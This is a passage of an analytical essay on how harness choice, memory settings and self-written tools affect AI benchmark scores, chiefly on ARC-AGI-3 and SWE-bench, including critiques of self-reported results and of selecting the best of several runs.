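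Another participant thought Symbolica's prompts were far too specific, but that banning all tools made no sense either. They compared testing a model without a standard Python interpreter to testing a mechanic without wrenches. The analogy suggests a compromise in which every model gets the same interpreter and nobody supplies anything made for the games. This would keep the comparison between providers fairly even and add no human knowledge of the games, and it would leak nothing if the interpreter had no network connection. Of the foundation's reasons, only the comparison with people would still count against this compromise.

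### What a provider can run behind its interface

Some critics doubted that the official test was free of harnesses. One commenter replying to lairv called the restriction arbitrary, since any use of tools requires a harness and the foundation had never defined which harnesses were valid. Another asked whether the chat versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, which call tools while they answer, count as having a harness.

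The foundation's paper leaves much of these critics' objection unanswered. It says that the official leaderboard will not use a harness, but some software has to pass each frame to the model and carry out its moves. It also acknowledges that models could be using their own tools behind the provider's interface, which it calls a "blackbox". Under its newer policy, the foundation enables no tools behind the model. This excludes tools that a customer can switch on or off, but not tools that a provider runs without telling its customers. A replay of the game wouldn't reveal those tools, because it would show only the resulting moves.

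The foundation's best answer is that it tests general-purpose services. For its verified leaderboard, ARC Prize requires commercial providers to have more than $10 million in monthly revenue, reasoning that a company with that many customers is under pressure to build something that works for all of them. Any hidden software would then be part of an ordinary product and unlikely to contain much written for ARC-AGI-3. Under this rule, "no harness" has a workable meaning: nobody has prepared the system specially for the test.

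Even that is hard to guarantee, because a model can also be prepared for a benchmark during training, which a ban on outside harnesses doesn't prevent. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the benchmark's own mapping of numbers to colours, although the prompt mentioned neither the mapping nor the benchmark. The foundation took this as a strong sign that ARC-AGI data was well represented in the model.

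The boundary between model and harness also shifts over time. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, began as an outside technique and later became part of OpenAI's o1 model. The foundation expects the best ideas from current harnesses to be built into models too. A technique would then count as outside help while a third party supplied it and as part of the model once the provider built it in, even if it did the same thing in both cases.

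The foundation used to describe its official test as having no harness. It now reports separate results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface and lets it keep notes, while the Provider Adapter harness uses the provider's own methods of managing context. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness.

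## The case for testing a model with the software it was built to use

Both scores came from the same model playing the same games, and neither harness gave it a code interpreter or web search. The harnesses differed in what they let the model remember. OpenAI says it trains its models to work with a kind of memory that the minimal interface lacks. The 37-point gap is therefore the main evidence for people who want to test each model in its developer's own software.

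Supporters of this approach make two claims. The first is that a model trained with particular software comes to depend on what that software does, such as keeping the model's earlier thoughts where it can reread them. A test that removes this support puts the model in conditions it wasn't trained in, so a low score may reflect the missing support rather than an inability to do the task. The second is that customers mostly get the model and the software together, so a score for the model alone describes something few of them will ever use.

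The second claim is a weak objection to ARC Prize, which isn't trying to predict how well a product works. The first is harder to dismiss, because even a test of general intelligence goes wrong if a quirk of the interface determines the score. ARC Prize can reply that a general intelligence ought to cope with an unfamiliar interface. The strength of that reply depends on what the interface takes away.

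### Two settings and a tripled score

In July 2026, OpenAI examined its model GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% on the semi-private games. The score seemed odd for a model that had finished the video game Pokémon FireRed. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI staff looked through some of the attempts and found that Sol thought for a long time before each move and made little progress. They traced much of the trouble to two features of the official harness.

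The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move. Models like Sol write out their reasoning before they reply, and only the reply counts as their answer. Suppose that on move 12 Sol works out that a blue cell is a key, and plans to fetch it and return to a door. On move 13 it would still have its past moves and the brief notes written with them, but not its reasoning. Unless the notes contained the plan, Sol would have to work it out again.

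The harness also cut the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so in a long game Sol eventually lost its first observations too.

OpenAI rebuilt the harness with its Responses API, the interface it recommends to developers, and turned on two settings that it also uses in ChatGPT and Codex. *Retained reasoning* keeps the model's private reasoning in the conversation, so its reasoning from move 12 is still available on move 13. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary instead of deleting the oldest part. Neither setting adds a tool, so Sol still had only the game's own moves and could not run code or look anything up.

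On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with both settings on. With the settings on, it also produced about a sixth as many output tokens (fragments of text), presumably because it no longer had to reinterpret the game on every turn. OpenAI estimates from the game logs that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

The experiment has limitations. OpenAI was testing its own model, on games that anyone can study, and its headline figures combine the two settings, so readers can't tell from them how much each contributed. The new harness also set its limit at 175,000 tokens instead of 175,000 characters. OpenAI considers these nearly equivalent because most of the text is game grids, where each character is one token. But a token of ordinary prose covers several characters, so the new limit left somewhat more room for notes and reasoning. None of this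 seems likely to explain a threefold increase.

The Decoder reported that ARC Prize responded by defending its standardised approach as the fair way to compare models. There was also a dispute about whether it had tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features of the Claude API. If it had, the standardised approach would have given some models fewer features than others.

The deeper disagreement is about whether losing its private reasoning should count against a model. ARC Prize deliberately makes the model responsible for choosing what to keep in its visible notes. Sol could have written its plans there, but apparently didn't do so well enough. Astra was much better at this. ARC Prize found that Astra's notes recorded objects, coordinates, rules and unfinished plans in a compact shorthand it invented, such as "P=(24,20), empty, facing west" for the player's position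 and state. Astra scored 62.7% with the minimal harness, compared with 7.8% for Sol. Note-taking may not explain much of that improvement, but it is a real ability, and the minimal harness rewards it. Training is unlikely to develop this ability if it always keeps the model's reasoning available. A low score on the Standard harness could therefore mean that a model learns new games badly, or that it learns them reasonably well but writes poor notes.

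### Astra at every level of effort

In September 2026, ARC Prize ran its own test of the effect. It ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at each of the six settings that control how much the model reasons. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, much as OpenAI had done with Sol.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
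|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

The gap is at least 35 points at every effort level, and 80 at low effort. These results are better evidence than OpenAI's own experiment because ARC Prize ran the tests, using games it had not published.

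Reasoning effort greatly affects scores with the Standard harness but hardly affects them with the Provider Adapter. Astra did far better with the adapter and effort set to none than with the Standard harness at maximum effort. With effort set to none, the model presumably produces little private reasoning, so the harness has little to retain. Compaction, or just a continuous conversation, may therefore matter more than retained reasoning, at least for Astra, but ARC Prize did not test compaction and retained reasoning separately.

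The adapter runs also cost less at every effort level. Across the public and semi-private games, Astra solved 167 combinations of game and effort level with both harnesses. On these, ARC Prize found that the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and finished about 3.66 times as fast. The benchmark measures efficiency by comparing the number of moves with a human baseline, and at maximum effort with the adapter, Astra needed fewer moves than that baseline on 96% of game levels.

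ARC Prize decided to report both results from then on, labelled by harness, because one shows how models compare on equal terms and the other shows how well each model does with its provider's support. It still believes that a future general intelligence should manage with the Standard harness.

Scores have since clustered near 100%. In late November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed 97.46% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in October, then 97.72% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 in November. The page gives one score per model and doesn't name the harness. Astra's 99.95% matches its best Provider Adapter result, so the other scores near 100% probably come from that harness too. The same column includes Sol's 7.78% and Claude Opus 5's 30.16%, which date from before ARC Prize began reporting results with the adapter. Anyone who reads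 the column as a record of progress will attribute to the models some of the gain that came from the change in harness.

The two harnesses can rank the same models differently. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by the blogger thezvi, reports that Fable 5.2 scored 79% with the Standard harness and 97.7% with its provider's. That puts it 16 points ahead of Astra with the Standard harness and about two points behind Astra's best result with a provider's harness. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so a two-point gap could easily be noise. The results with providers' harnesses are now little help in judging which of the leading models is best. Even someone who thinks the Standard harness represents the models poorly has a practical reason to keep it, because it still separates them.

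### When the aim is to find the ceiling

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities have a different reason to give a model more than the minimum. They want to know the most it could do for a determined user. *Elicitation* means giving a model the tools, prompts and resources that bring out its best performance.

Suppose a developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that can break into a certain kind of system unaided. An evaluator tests a new model through a bare interface, and it fails. That result applies only to the bare interface, and an attacker could use a different one. If the model would have succeeded with a shell and a better memory, the test has understated the risk, and the developer may release the model without the safeguards. A test that overstates the risk leads to unnecessary precautions, but that usually does less harm than understating it.

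This argument goes further than the case for testing a model as its developer sells it, because the developer's software may not bring out the model's best either. On the public games, for example, Sol scored 13.3% with the official harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, reports a score of 95.35% with Schema, a harness in which the model writes each game's rules as a program and plans its moves with it. That last figure is self-reported and unverified, but if it is roughly right, 38.3% was far below the limit of Sol's ability, even though the settings came from the company that made the model.

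Results in security work can be just as sensitive to the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* mentions in passing that a cheap harness overturned a ranking of AI threats by the consultancy Booz Allen.

So an evaluator who looks for the best a model can do can only report the best result found so far. That result can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but can never quite rule one out. It is also a poor basis for comparing models. If an evaluator spends a month improving one model's harness and a day on another's, the scores partly reflect that difference in time.

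### Settings chosen by the company being scored

A similar problem arises when each company brings its own software. The website Noqta describes the worry that the leaderboard would then measure engineering budgets instead of models. It also reports that Chollet would allow "general-purpose API settings available to all API users" if testers disclose the settings and the cost, but would not allow harnesses made to solve the benchmark. Retained reasoning and compaction qualify, since any developer using OpenAI's API can turn them on.

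But OpenAI has an interest in which conditions become the standard, because these settings triple its score. It recommends that people comparing models rely on tests that use these settings, which it says best match real use in ChatGPT and Codex. This is reasonable advice for someone choosing a product.

The launch of Astra showed how easily readers can lose track of test conditions. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". Many people compared this with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness, and TNW admits that its launch coverage did the same. On that same harness, Astra scored 62.7%. This is still a very large improvement over Sol, but the mismatched comparison exaggerated it.

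A company that can choose among many settings can also run all of them and publish the best result. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the term "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves. The noisier the test, the more this inflates the score. If six set-ups have the same true score, and their measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of three points, the highest of the six will on average be nearly four points too high. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations carry noise of a few percentage points.

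Choosing the best score in this way can't explain Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. Its six Provider Adapter scores average 98.3%, so choosing the best added less than two points, and even the worst is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. Selection may explain why the draft announcement that OpenAI sent to journalists gave 98.6%, Astra's score at maximum effort, while the published version gave at least 99.9%, its score at high effort. Fortune also found that OpenAI had changed five other figures after publication, not all of them in Astra's favour. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores routinely change in the last hours before a launch, and proposed that companies state what changed whenever they revise one.

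Outsiders may also be unable to reproduce a score. One of the revised figures, Sol's 11.5% on the security benchmark ExploitBench, came from a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell. No customer can use Sol that way, which undercuts the case for testing models as customers use them. An outsider could more easily repeat a Provider Adapter run, at least on the public games, because ARC Prize publishes its testing software for both harnesses and the adapter relies on documented features. But the reasoning that the adapter carries from one request to the next is hidden even from ARC Prize, whereas anyone can read the notes that the model kept with the Standard harness.

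Customers of ChatGPT and Codex get the two settings along with the model, so TNW isn't quite fair to conclude that an assembled system scored 99.9% while the product on sale is a model. The criticism applies better to developers who call Astra from their own software and leave the settings off. For them, the Standard harness may be the more relevant test.

### Near-perfect scores from harness makers

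Other groups have built harnesses around models they didn't train, and several report scores close to 100%. These results are better evidence that software affects scores in general than that a model should be tested with its developer's own software. They also need more checking.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* is a typical example. Strands Agents, which makes open-source software for building agents, reports that Claude Opus 5 completed every level with the Strands Agents harness, and compares this with the 30.16% that Opus 5 scored in ARC Prize's test. But ARC Prize used the semi-private games and a harness with no tools. Strands Agents ran 25 games, which is the size of the public set, and gave the model a shell, file tools and a searchable log of its past moves. It doesn't mention any verification by ARC Prize.

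Strands Agents describes the harness as the one that developers use in production, but, as with Symbolica, someone had to connect a general product to ARC-AGI-3. Although the agent software may well be general, the code that Strands Agents shows wraps it in functions adapted from PRO-LONG, a harness for that benchmark. These functions tell the agent to write its moves to a file in the game's format.

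In August, Bedi (2026) reported in *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* a perfect score with GPT-5.6 for Agno, another agent software company, and called it verified by an official ARC scorecard. That scorecard covers only the public games, while ARC Prize's own test uses hidden ones. Agno's table also describes the run as "warm", apparently meaning that the agent started with notes from earlier play. In the same table, a small Gemini model scored 37.33% from a cold start and 96.42% with the notes that GPT-5.6 had written. The human baseline comes from people seeing each game for the first time, so only the cold result is comparable with it.

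| System | Model | Reported score | Games | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strands Agents | Claude Opus 5 | 99.95% | 25, the size of the public set | None mentioned |
| Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8, with Claude Fable 5 for reruns | 98.98% | Public | Self-reported |
| Schema, by Zeng and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.35% | Public | Self-reported |
| Agno | GPT-5.6, warm start | 100.00% | Public | Scorecard for the public games |

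Schema's two scores also involve some selection. If a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model or a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. They disclose this rule and applied it to every game, so the scores fairly describe a system that gets a second attempt. But the rule raises the average even if the stronger model or higher setting plays no better. Suppose a system scores 100 on a game half the time and 60 the other half, for an average of 80. Rerunning the game after every 60, with the same odds, would raise the average to 90.

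By late November 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* was again showing self-reported results for ARC-AGI-3, all on the public games. Three systems scored at least 99%: Tycho (100.0%), Retrodict (99.9%) and baseline1 (99.0%), at costs between $400 and $2,986. The leaderboard did not include NVIDIA's AVO or any of the systems in the table above. ARC Prize asks readers to check the submissions themselves.

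Many separate groups report scores near 100% on the public games, and they are unlikely to all be wrong. Their systems' scores on the semi-private games are harder to predict. ARC Prize now expects higher scores there because it considers the public games harder, but with the official harness, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

Besides better memory, the successful harnesses provide a way to write and run code. The model in baseline1 writes a Python program that simulates the game and plans its moves in it, and Tycho can have one written for the same purpose. The Opus 5 agent from Strands Agents wrote 734 scripts, about 29 for each game. But being able to run code is not enough by itself. ARC Prize adapted the OpenClaw harness to the public games in May 2026 and allowed it memory and code execution, and it scored 5.2%.

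## The case for letting agents write their own tools

Supporters of self-written tools would give a model full credit for the programs it writes during a test. They consider tool-making an ability in its own right, since the model has to identify where a program would help, write it and get it to work. A test can't measure this ability if it provides no interpreter, or if it supplies finished tools that the model only has to choose from and call correctly.

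In *Live-SWE-agent*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) make this case for software repair. Their agent starts with only a shell and writes other tools as it works. They argue that the agent's score therefore reflects both how well a model makes tools and how well it fixes bugs, and that few evaluations have covered tool-making.

On this view, the model should get no credit for a tool that a person supplied. ARC Prize's objection to harnesses leads to the same rule, because it objects to human understanding getting into the score. Writing a maze solver for a game requires recognising that the game is a maze. A researcher who supplies the solver has done this for the model, but a model that writes the solver after twenty moves in a game it has never seen has done it itself.

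Under the rule, a program counts in the model's favour only if the model wrote it, whatever the program does. Schema, one of the harnesses with a score near 100%, gives the model a ready-made tool for testing its version of the game's rules against past moves. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that wrote its own program for the same purpose, regress.py, although its instructions didn't ask for one.

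### How an agent makes a tool

Most systems go through some or all of six steps. Suppose an agent is playing an unfamiliar game on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells, and has a code interpreter and a record of its past moves.

1. The agent notices a repeated need. On every turn it has to find its own piece among 4,096 cells, and it has already miscounted the columns twice.
2. It writes a program that finds the piece and predicts where each key will move it.
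3. It checks the program against its observations. Over the 30 moves so far, the program predicts 27 correctly. In the other three, the piece was next to a grey cell and didn't move. The agent adds a rule that grey cells are walls, and all 30 predictions now match.
4. It stores the program in a file, with a note on what the program does.
5. It calls the program again on later turns. It can now also try out a long route in the program before it makes a move in the game.
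6. It repairs the program when a prediction fails. On the third level, the piece turns out to be able to push some grey cells. The agent changes the rule, then reruns the earlier moves to make sure that the new version still predicts them.

The check in step 3 catches errors before the agent wastes any moves on them, but it can't prove that the rules are right, because 30 moves on one level may not show what happens on the next.

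Repairs can also break something that used to work. *Harness Continual Learning* (2026) describes a formal safeguard against this, in which the revised version stays separate from the one in use until an evaluator accepts it. The evaluator considers whether the revision is valid, improves on the current case and preserves behaviour that was reliable before.

### Tool makers and skill libraries in 2023

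Two systems from 2023 established much of this approach. In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, Cai and colleagues had a strong, expensive model write a Python function to solve a type of problem, based on a few examples. A cheaper model then called the function on later problems of the same type. The expensive model had to write each function only once, so the savings grew with the number of problems.

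Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, wrote a program for each new skill it learned, such as making a stone tool or fighting a zombie, and kept a library of the programs that worked. When it had a new goal, it looked up the most relevant programs and could combine them into longer ones.

In both systems, the designers had largely decided when the model would write a program. Cai and colleagues sorted problems into types in advance, and Voyager acted in the game by writing code. More recent systems let the agent decide whether a tool is worth making.

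### Tools for one bug at a time

Live-SWE-agent is a small modification of mini-SWE-agent, the harness behind SWE-bench's "bash-only" comparison. The initial prompt explains how to make a tool, which can be any script that runs in the sandbox, and tells the agent that its tools don't need to be general. After each command, the harness adds a short message asking the agent to review its work and decide whether a new tool would help.

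Many of the resulting tools are improved versions of ordinary commands. One agent wrote an editing program that prints a warning if the text it should replace isn't in the file. The standard shell command for this reports success even when it has changed nothing, so an agent that relies on it may treat a bug as fixed when it isn't. Another agent wrote a search program that skips irrelevant folders and shows at most 20 matches, which keeps the prompt short.

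Other tools suit only one task. While working on a bug in library catalogue software, an agent wrote a program that displays catalogue records, including binary ones, in readable form. Xia and colleagues use this example to explain why the agent doesn't make all its tools at the start. It has to work on the bug for a while before it can tell that it needs to read those records.

On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, all four models they tested did better with Live-SWE-agent than with the plain harness:

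| Model | Solved, mini-SWE-agent | Solved, Live-SWE-agent | Cost per task, mini-SWE-agent | Cost per task, Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 59.8% | 63.0% | $0.04 | $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% | $0.28 | $0.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% | $0.56 | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% | $0.46 | $0.48 |

The gains are between 3.2 and 4.8 points, or 16 to 24 more repairs out of 500. One model could gain that much by luck, but it is less likely that all four did. On SWE-bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45.8% of 731 tasks with Live-SWE-agent and 43.6% with SWE-agent, a harness of nearly 7,000 lines with hand-built file tools. The tools the model wrote for itself were therefore at least roughly as good as the hand-built ones.

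Xia and colleagues also tested which part of the design mattered. On 50 randomly chosen tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 62% with the plain harness, 64% with the instructions about tools but no reminders, and 76% with both. The reminders raised the number of tools only slightly, from 2.92 to 3.28 per task, but Xia and colleagues think the reminders led the agent to make tools better suited to the particular bug. A regular prompt to stop and think might also have helped for reasons unrelated to tools. The sample of 50 tasks is small, and its results differ from those on the full benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained 14 points on the sample but only 4.8 on the full benchmark, and GPT-5-Mini lost two points on the sample but gained 3.2 on the full benchmark.

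The weakest model tested, GPT-5-Nano, fell from 44% to 14% on the same 50 tasks. It failed to identify what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. This result gives some support to testing tool-making, since a test on which every model did equally well would measure very little.

The advantage may not have lasted as models have improved. The project's own page, *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), reports 79.2% on SWE-bench Verified with Claude Opus 4.5. But Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified*, a collection of results from other sources, listed Live-SWE-agent at 74.6% with that model in April 2026, below plain mini-SWE-agent at 76.2%. The runs may have used different settings. If the lower figure is right, a stronger model may gain little from the extra instructions, perhaps because it already writes a script when it needs one.

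### Testing a simulator on recorded moves

PRO-LONG, from researchers at Duke University, adds only a log to an ordinary coding agent. After every move in a game, the harness records the agent's plan, its move and the resulting board. The log can grow to more than 320,000 lines, too many for the agent to read at once, so the agent writes programs to search it.

Some agents also used the log to test a simulator. In the game s5i5, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had written a simulator containing the rules as it understood them. On level 7 it wrote a script that ran its recorded moves through the simulator and compared each predicted board with the board in the log. A mismatch showed that one of the rules was wrong, and the model revised it. This check requires no new moves in the game.

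In another game, m0r0, the player controls two blocks in a maze. GPT-5.5 wrote a simulator, added a switch to it on a later level, and searched for routes, some more than 50 moves long, that would bring both blocks to the right places. GPT-5.5 scored 100% in all five runs, while the same agent without the log averaged 34.2%. Both agents could write code, so the difference comes from the log, which gave the code a complete record to work on.

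Fox and colleagues measured the contribution of code separately by giving GPT-5.5 the log and adding tools one group at a time. It scored 23.1% across the public games when it could only read files, 27.2% with text search, 38.3% with Python and 41.2% with tools for writing and editing files. The largest gain came from Python, which lets the agent write its own programs instead of only searching for patterns.

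The model also seems to have come up with much of its method without human advice. The prompt for baseline1, another ARC-AGI-3 harness, is about 600 lines long and includes instructions to write a simulator of the game and keep it up to date. PRO-LONG's prompt is about 30 lines long and doesn't mention simulators. With GPT-5.5 and a limit of 500 moves per game, baseline1 scored 45.1%, only 3.9 points more than PRO-LONG, and used 5.8 times as many tokens.

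But even PRO-LONG's 30-line prompt contains some advice. It tells the agent to read boards with a program instead of by eye, and suggests grouping connected cells into objects and saving helper functions. Anyone who wants to credit a model only for its own tools has to decide how much prompting to allow, because a person can supply the idea for a tool and leave the model only to write the code.

### The programs Astra wrote for a maze

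ARC Prize used the PRO-LONG harness to test GPT-6 Astra with code execution. Astra wrote its own tools, including programs for reading the board, modelling the game and planning moves. For the more complicated games, these tools grew into small libraries. The clearest example is tu93, a maze with guards and moving patrols.

Astra began with navigation and wrote maze_solver.py. A maze solver typically lists every square the player can reach in one move, then every square within two moves, and so on until it reaches the exit. The first route it finds is the shortest. If the maze has 100 open squares, the program checks at most 100 positions.

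Guards make this harder because the program has to track which guards are still there, as well as the player's position, to know which moves are safe. With three guards, each present or gone, there are eight combinations for every square, or 800 situations in all. Astra added the rules for fighting in combat_solver.py.

For the patrols, it wrote patrol_solver.py. A square that is safe now may be dangerous two turns later, so a planner also has to account for time. If the patrols repeated their route every six turns, the 800 situations would become 4,800. A program can search that many almost instantly, but a model would have great difficulty tracking them in written reasoning.

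Astra also wrote sync_state.py, which compared its predictions with what happened in the game. It needed this check because the solvers relied on Astra's understanding of the rules. If Astra had a rule about patrols wrong, a plan could work in the simulator and fail in the game.

Nobody told Astra that tu93 was a maze or that the patrols followed a pattern, so it had to work out the rules before it could write a program that used them. Supporters of self-written tools think Astra deserves credit for working out the rules. However, ARC Prize gives no score for the run, and Astra may not have needed the programs, since it came close to a perfect score without an interpreter when it used the Provider Adapter harness.

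### Whether keeping the tools helps

Live-SWE-agent starts each task without the tools from earlier ones. Continual Harness, by contrast, preserves what the agent makes over a long run and keeps revising it. Its developers first used it on Pokémon games. In *Continual Harness* (2026), Karten describes a version for ARC-AGI-3 with four parts that the agent can edit:

- a system prompt, which holds its current strategy, planned experiments and known mistakes;
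- a memory of facts and possible rules, each with a confidence rating from 1 for an untested guess to 5 for a rule that the agent has confirmed repeatedly;
- skills, which are Python programs that analyse the board or make moves;
- subagents, which handle particular kinds of subtask.

A separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw trace at regular intervals and whenever the agent finishes a level or loses. It looks for evidence about how the game works and rewrites the four parts to match, without restarting the game. A rule the agent worked out on level 2 can then become part of a program it uses on level 5.

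Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the public games with Gemini 3.1 Pro, for $774. Karten compared it with Hermes, another agent that can run code and save skills. With the same model, Hermes scored 8.25% for $5,674. Hermes completed more levels, 70 against 64, but took far more moves, and ARC-AGI-3 penalises extra moves heavily.

Karten attributes much of the difference to saved skills, which produced 62% of Continual Harness's moves. Of the 18,717 tool calls Hermes made, 86% ran code and only 0.07%, or about 13 calls, saved skills or memories. Hermes kept rewriting the same kinds of program and throwing them away.

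Some of the difference between Continual Harness and Hermes comes from their stopping rules. Continual Harness stopped playing a game once it had used five times the human baseline number of moves on a level, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 moves. Hermes therefore had more chances to finish levels slowly, which raised its average number of moves and probably its cost. The rules can't explain its lower score, though, because continuing to play could only add to it. A level that takes more than five times the baseline still earns some credit, though less than 4%.

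PRO-LONG tests storage more directly, and its result is rather different. After every call to the agent, Fox and colleagues deleted everything GPT-5.5 had saved, including its programs. Its score fell only from 41.2% to 40.7%, well within the margin of error, while the score of an agent without the game log fell from 24.0% to 19.9%. With a complete log, the agent could presumably recreate any program it needed. Storage seems to matter more when the agent can't go back to the original evidence, so the large share of moves from saved skills in Continual Harness doesn't prove that the agent would have done much worse without them.

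A stored tool can also carry an error or a security problem from one task to the next. Karten acknowledges that misleading evidence can distort the agent's understanding of a game, and wants the Refiner to check evidence more carefully before turning it into a memory or skill.

In *Prime Agent*, Karten, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deal with part of this problem by keeping old versions, so the agent can undo a bad revision. Their system combines Continual Harness with a Python session that stays open throughout the run, and uses a prompt adapted from PRO-LONG. They report a score of 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3, compared with 30% from an outside result. The lower score didn't come from a matched run of their own, and they accept that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the harness.

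### OpenClaw and the limits of permission

OpenClaw is a counterexample, since it could run code but scored only 5.2% in May 2026. ARC Prize spent $2,912 on the run, which used Claude Opus 4.7, according to Karten. That model had scored 0.18% on the semi-private games in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, so OpenClaw may have helped a little, although the two scores come from different games.

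A lack of programming ability is an unlikely explanation. Fox and colleagues report that the older Claude Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% with PRO-LONG, and that the log added between 15.7 and 21.0 percentage points for each model they tested. Opus 4.6 must therefore have scored between about 21% and 27% as an ordinary coding agent without the log. Like OpenClaw, it was allowed to run code, but it scored at least four times as high.

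Karten suggests that OpenClaw kept most of what it learned as text rather than turning it into programs. This is plausible, but Karten helped build a competing system and gives no count of the programs OpenClaw wrote. OpenClaw may also have presented the games badly or managed its memory poorly.

Other systems have also been able to make tools without always doing so. The plain mini-SWE-agent had a shell throughout the Live-SWE-agent experiments, so it could have written scripts, but Xia and colleagues counted no custom tools. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 worked on speeding up the training of a small language model in two harnesses. In Prime Agent, it wrote a function for launching experiments and used it about 90 times for preliminary tests and for all 19 of its confirmed records. In Moonshot's own harness, it edited the files directly and built nothing similar.

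Even so, the choice of harness made little difference to the final training results compared with the noise in the experiment. A model can write a sensible tool and still do no better with it, if the work was manageable without it or the tool didn't address the hard part.

Writing a model of a game and checking it doesn't guarantee a high score. ARC Prize's community leaderboard lists 19.8% for Polyphony, whose agent builds and verifies Python files for each game, and 78.4% for OPINE-World, in which one agent plays while another rewrites and tests a simulator. Both scores are self-reported and the systems had very different budgets, so the scores can't rank the two methods. Tool-making doesn't always seem to require a leading language model, since the prize-winning agent from Tufa Labs uses a small open one, according to ARC Prize.

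### Grading the tools themselves

If an agent makes its own tools and then fails a task, you can't tell from the score whether the tools were bad or the agent used them badly. In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind Live-SWE-agent, try to separate these two causes. Their benchmark covers 508 tools in 86 sets, for purposes such as managing files, analysing data and planning travel.

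In Tool-Genesis, the model receives a description of what the tools should do, but no specification. It must first design the interface by deciding which tools to offer and what inputs each one takes, then write a program that provides them. Tool-Genesis grades the result in four layers.

The lowest layer checks whether the program starts, responds, and returns a valid list of its tools. The next layer compares the program's interface with that of a working reference version. This layer's F1 score is high only if the model has covered most of the reference tools and added few that don't belong.

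Layer 3 runs the tools on test inputs that the model hasn't seen. The strict version of these tests includes invalid and extreme inputs. In layer 4, a fairly small model, Qwen3-14B, tries to complete realistic tasks with the tools, and another model judges the outcome. Because the same small model uses all the tools, a strong model can't make up for a poor tool by using it cleverly. The small model also attempts the tasks with the reference tools, which gives an upper limit for comparison.

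Xia and colleagues tested each model both with a single attempt to write everything and with up to ten steps in which it could run its program, see what went wrong and fix it.

| Layer and measure | GPT-5.1, one attempt | GPT-5.1, with repair | Gemini 3 Flash, one attempt | Gemini 3 Flash, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: valid list of tools | 82.6% | 89.5% | 87.2% | 84.9% |
| 1: program starts and responds | 75.9% | 94.1% | 14.0% | 97.7% |
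| 2: match with reference interface (F1) | 0.688 | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.912 |
| 3: tests, relaxed | 28.1% | 42.1% | 8.4% | 44.8% |
| 3: tests, strict | 16.1% | 24.6% | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| 4: success on tasks | 37.2% | 60.4% | 10.3% | 58.1% |

Models can do much better when they are allowed to repair their programs. With only one attempt, Gemini 3 Flash rarely produced a program that would start and looked far worse than GPT-5.1. With repair, the two were nearly equal, and Claude 3.5 Haiku rose from 1.2% to 47.2% on the final tasks. A test that allowed only one attempt would therefore be a poor measure of how well these models make tools in practice, where they can normally run their code and fix it.

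Even with repair, only about a quarter of the tools passed the strict tests, although most of their interfaces were close to the reference versions. The models could usually work out what tools were needed and get them to run, but the tools often failed on unusual inputs. The success rate on the final tasks was much higher, perhaps because those tasks seldom involve such inputs.

The exact figures may be unreliable, because the paper's text gives 72.6% for Gemini 3 Flash's strict tests after repair, while its results table gives 25.5%. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

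Tool-Genesis also doesn't test whether a model can recognize when it needs a tool, because the model is told from the outset to make tools and roughly what they should do. Live-SWE-agent and the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses do require the agent to recognize the need, but they grade only the finished task. A benchmark for the whole ability would have to let the agent decide when to make a tool, then test that tool separately on inputs the agent hadn't seen.

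## Whether self-written tools change what a score measures

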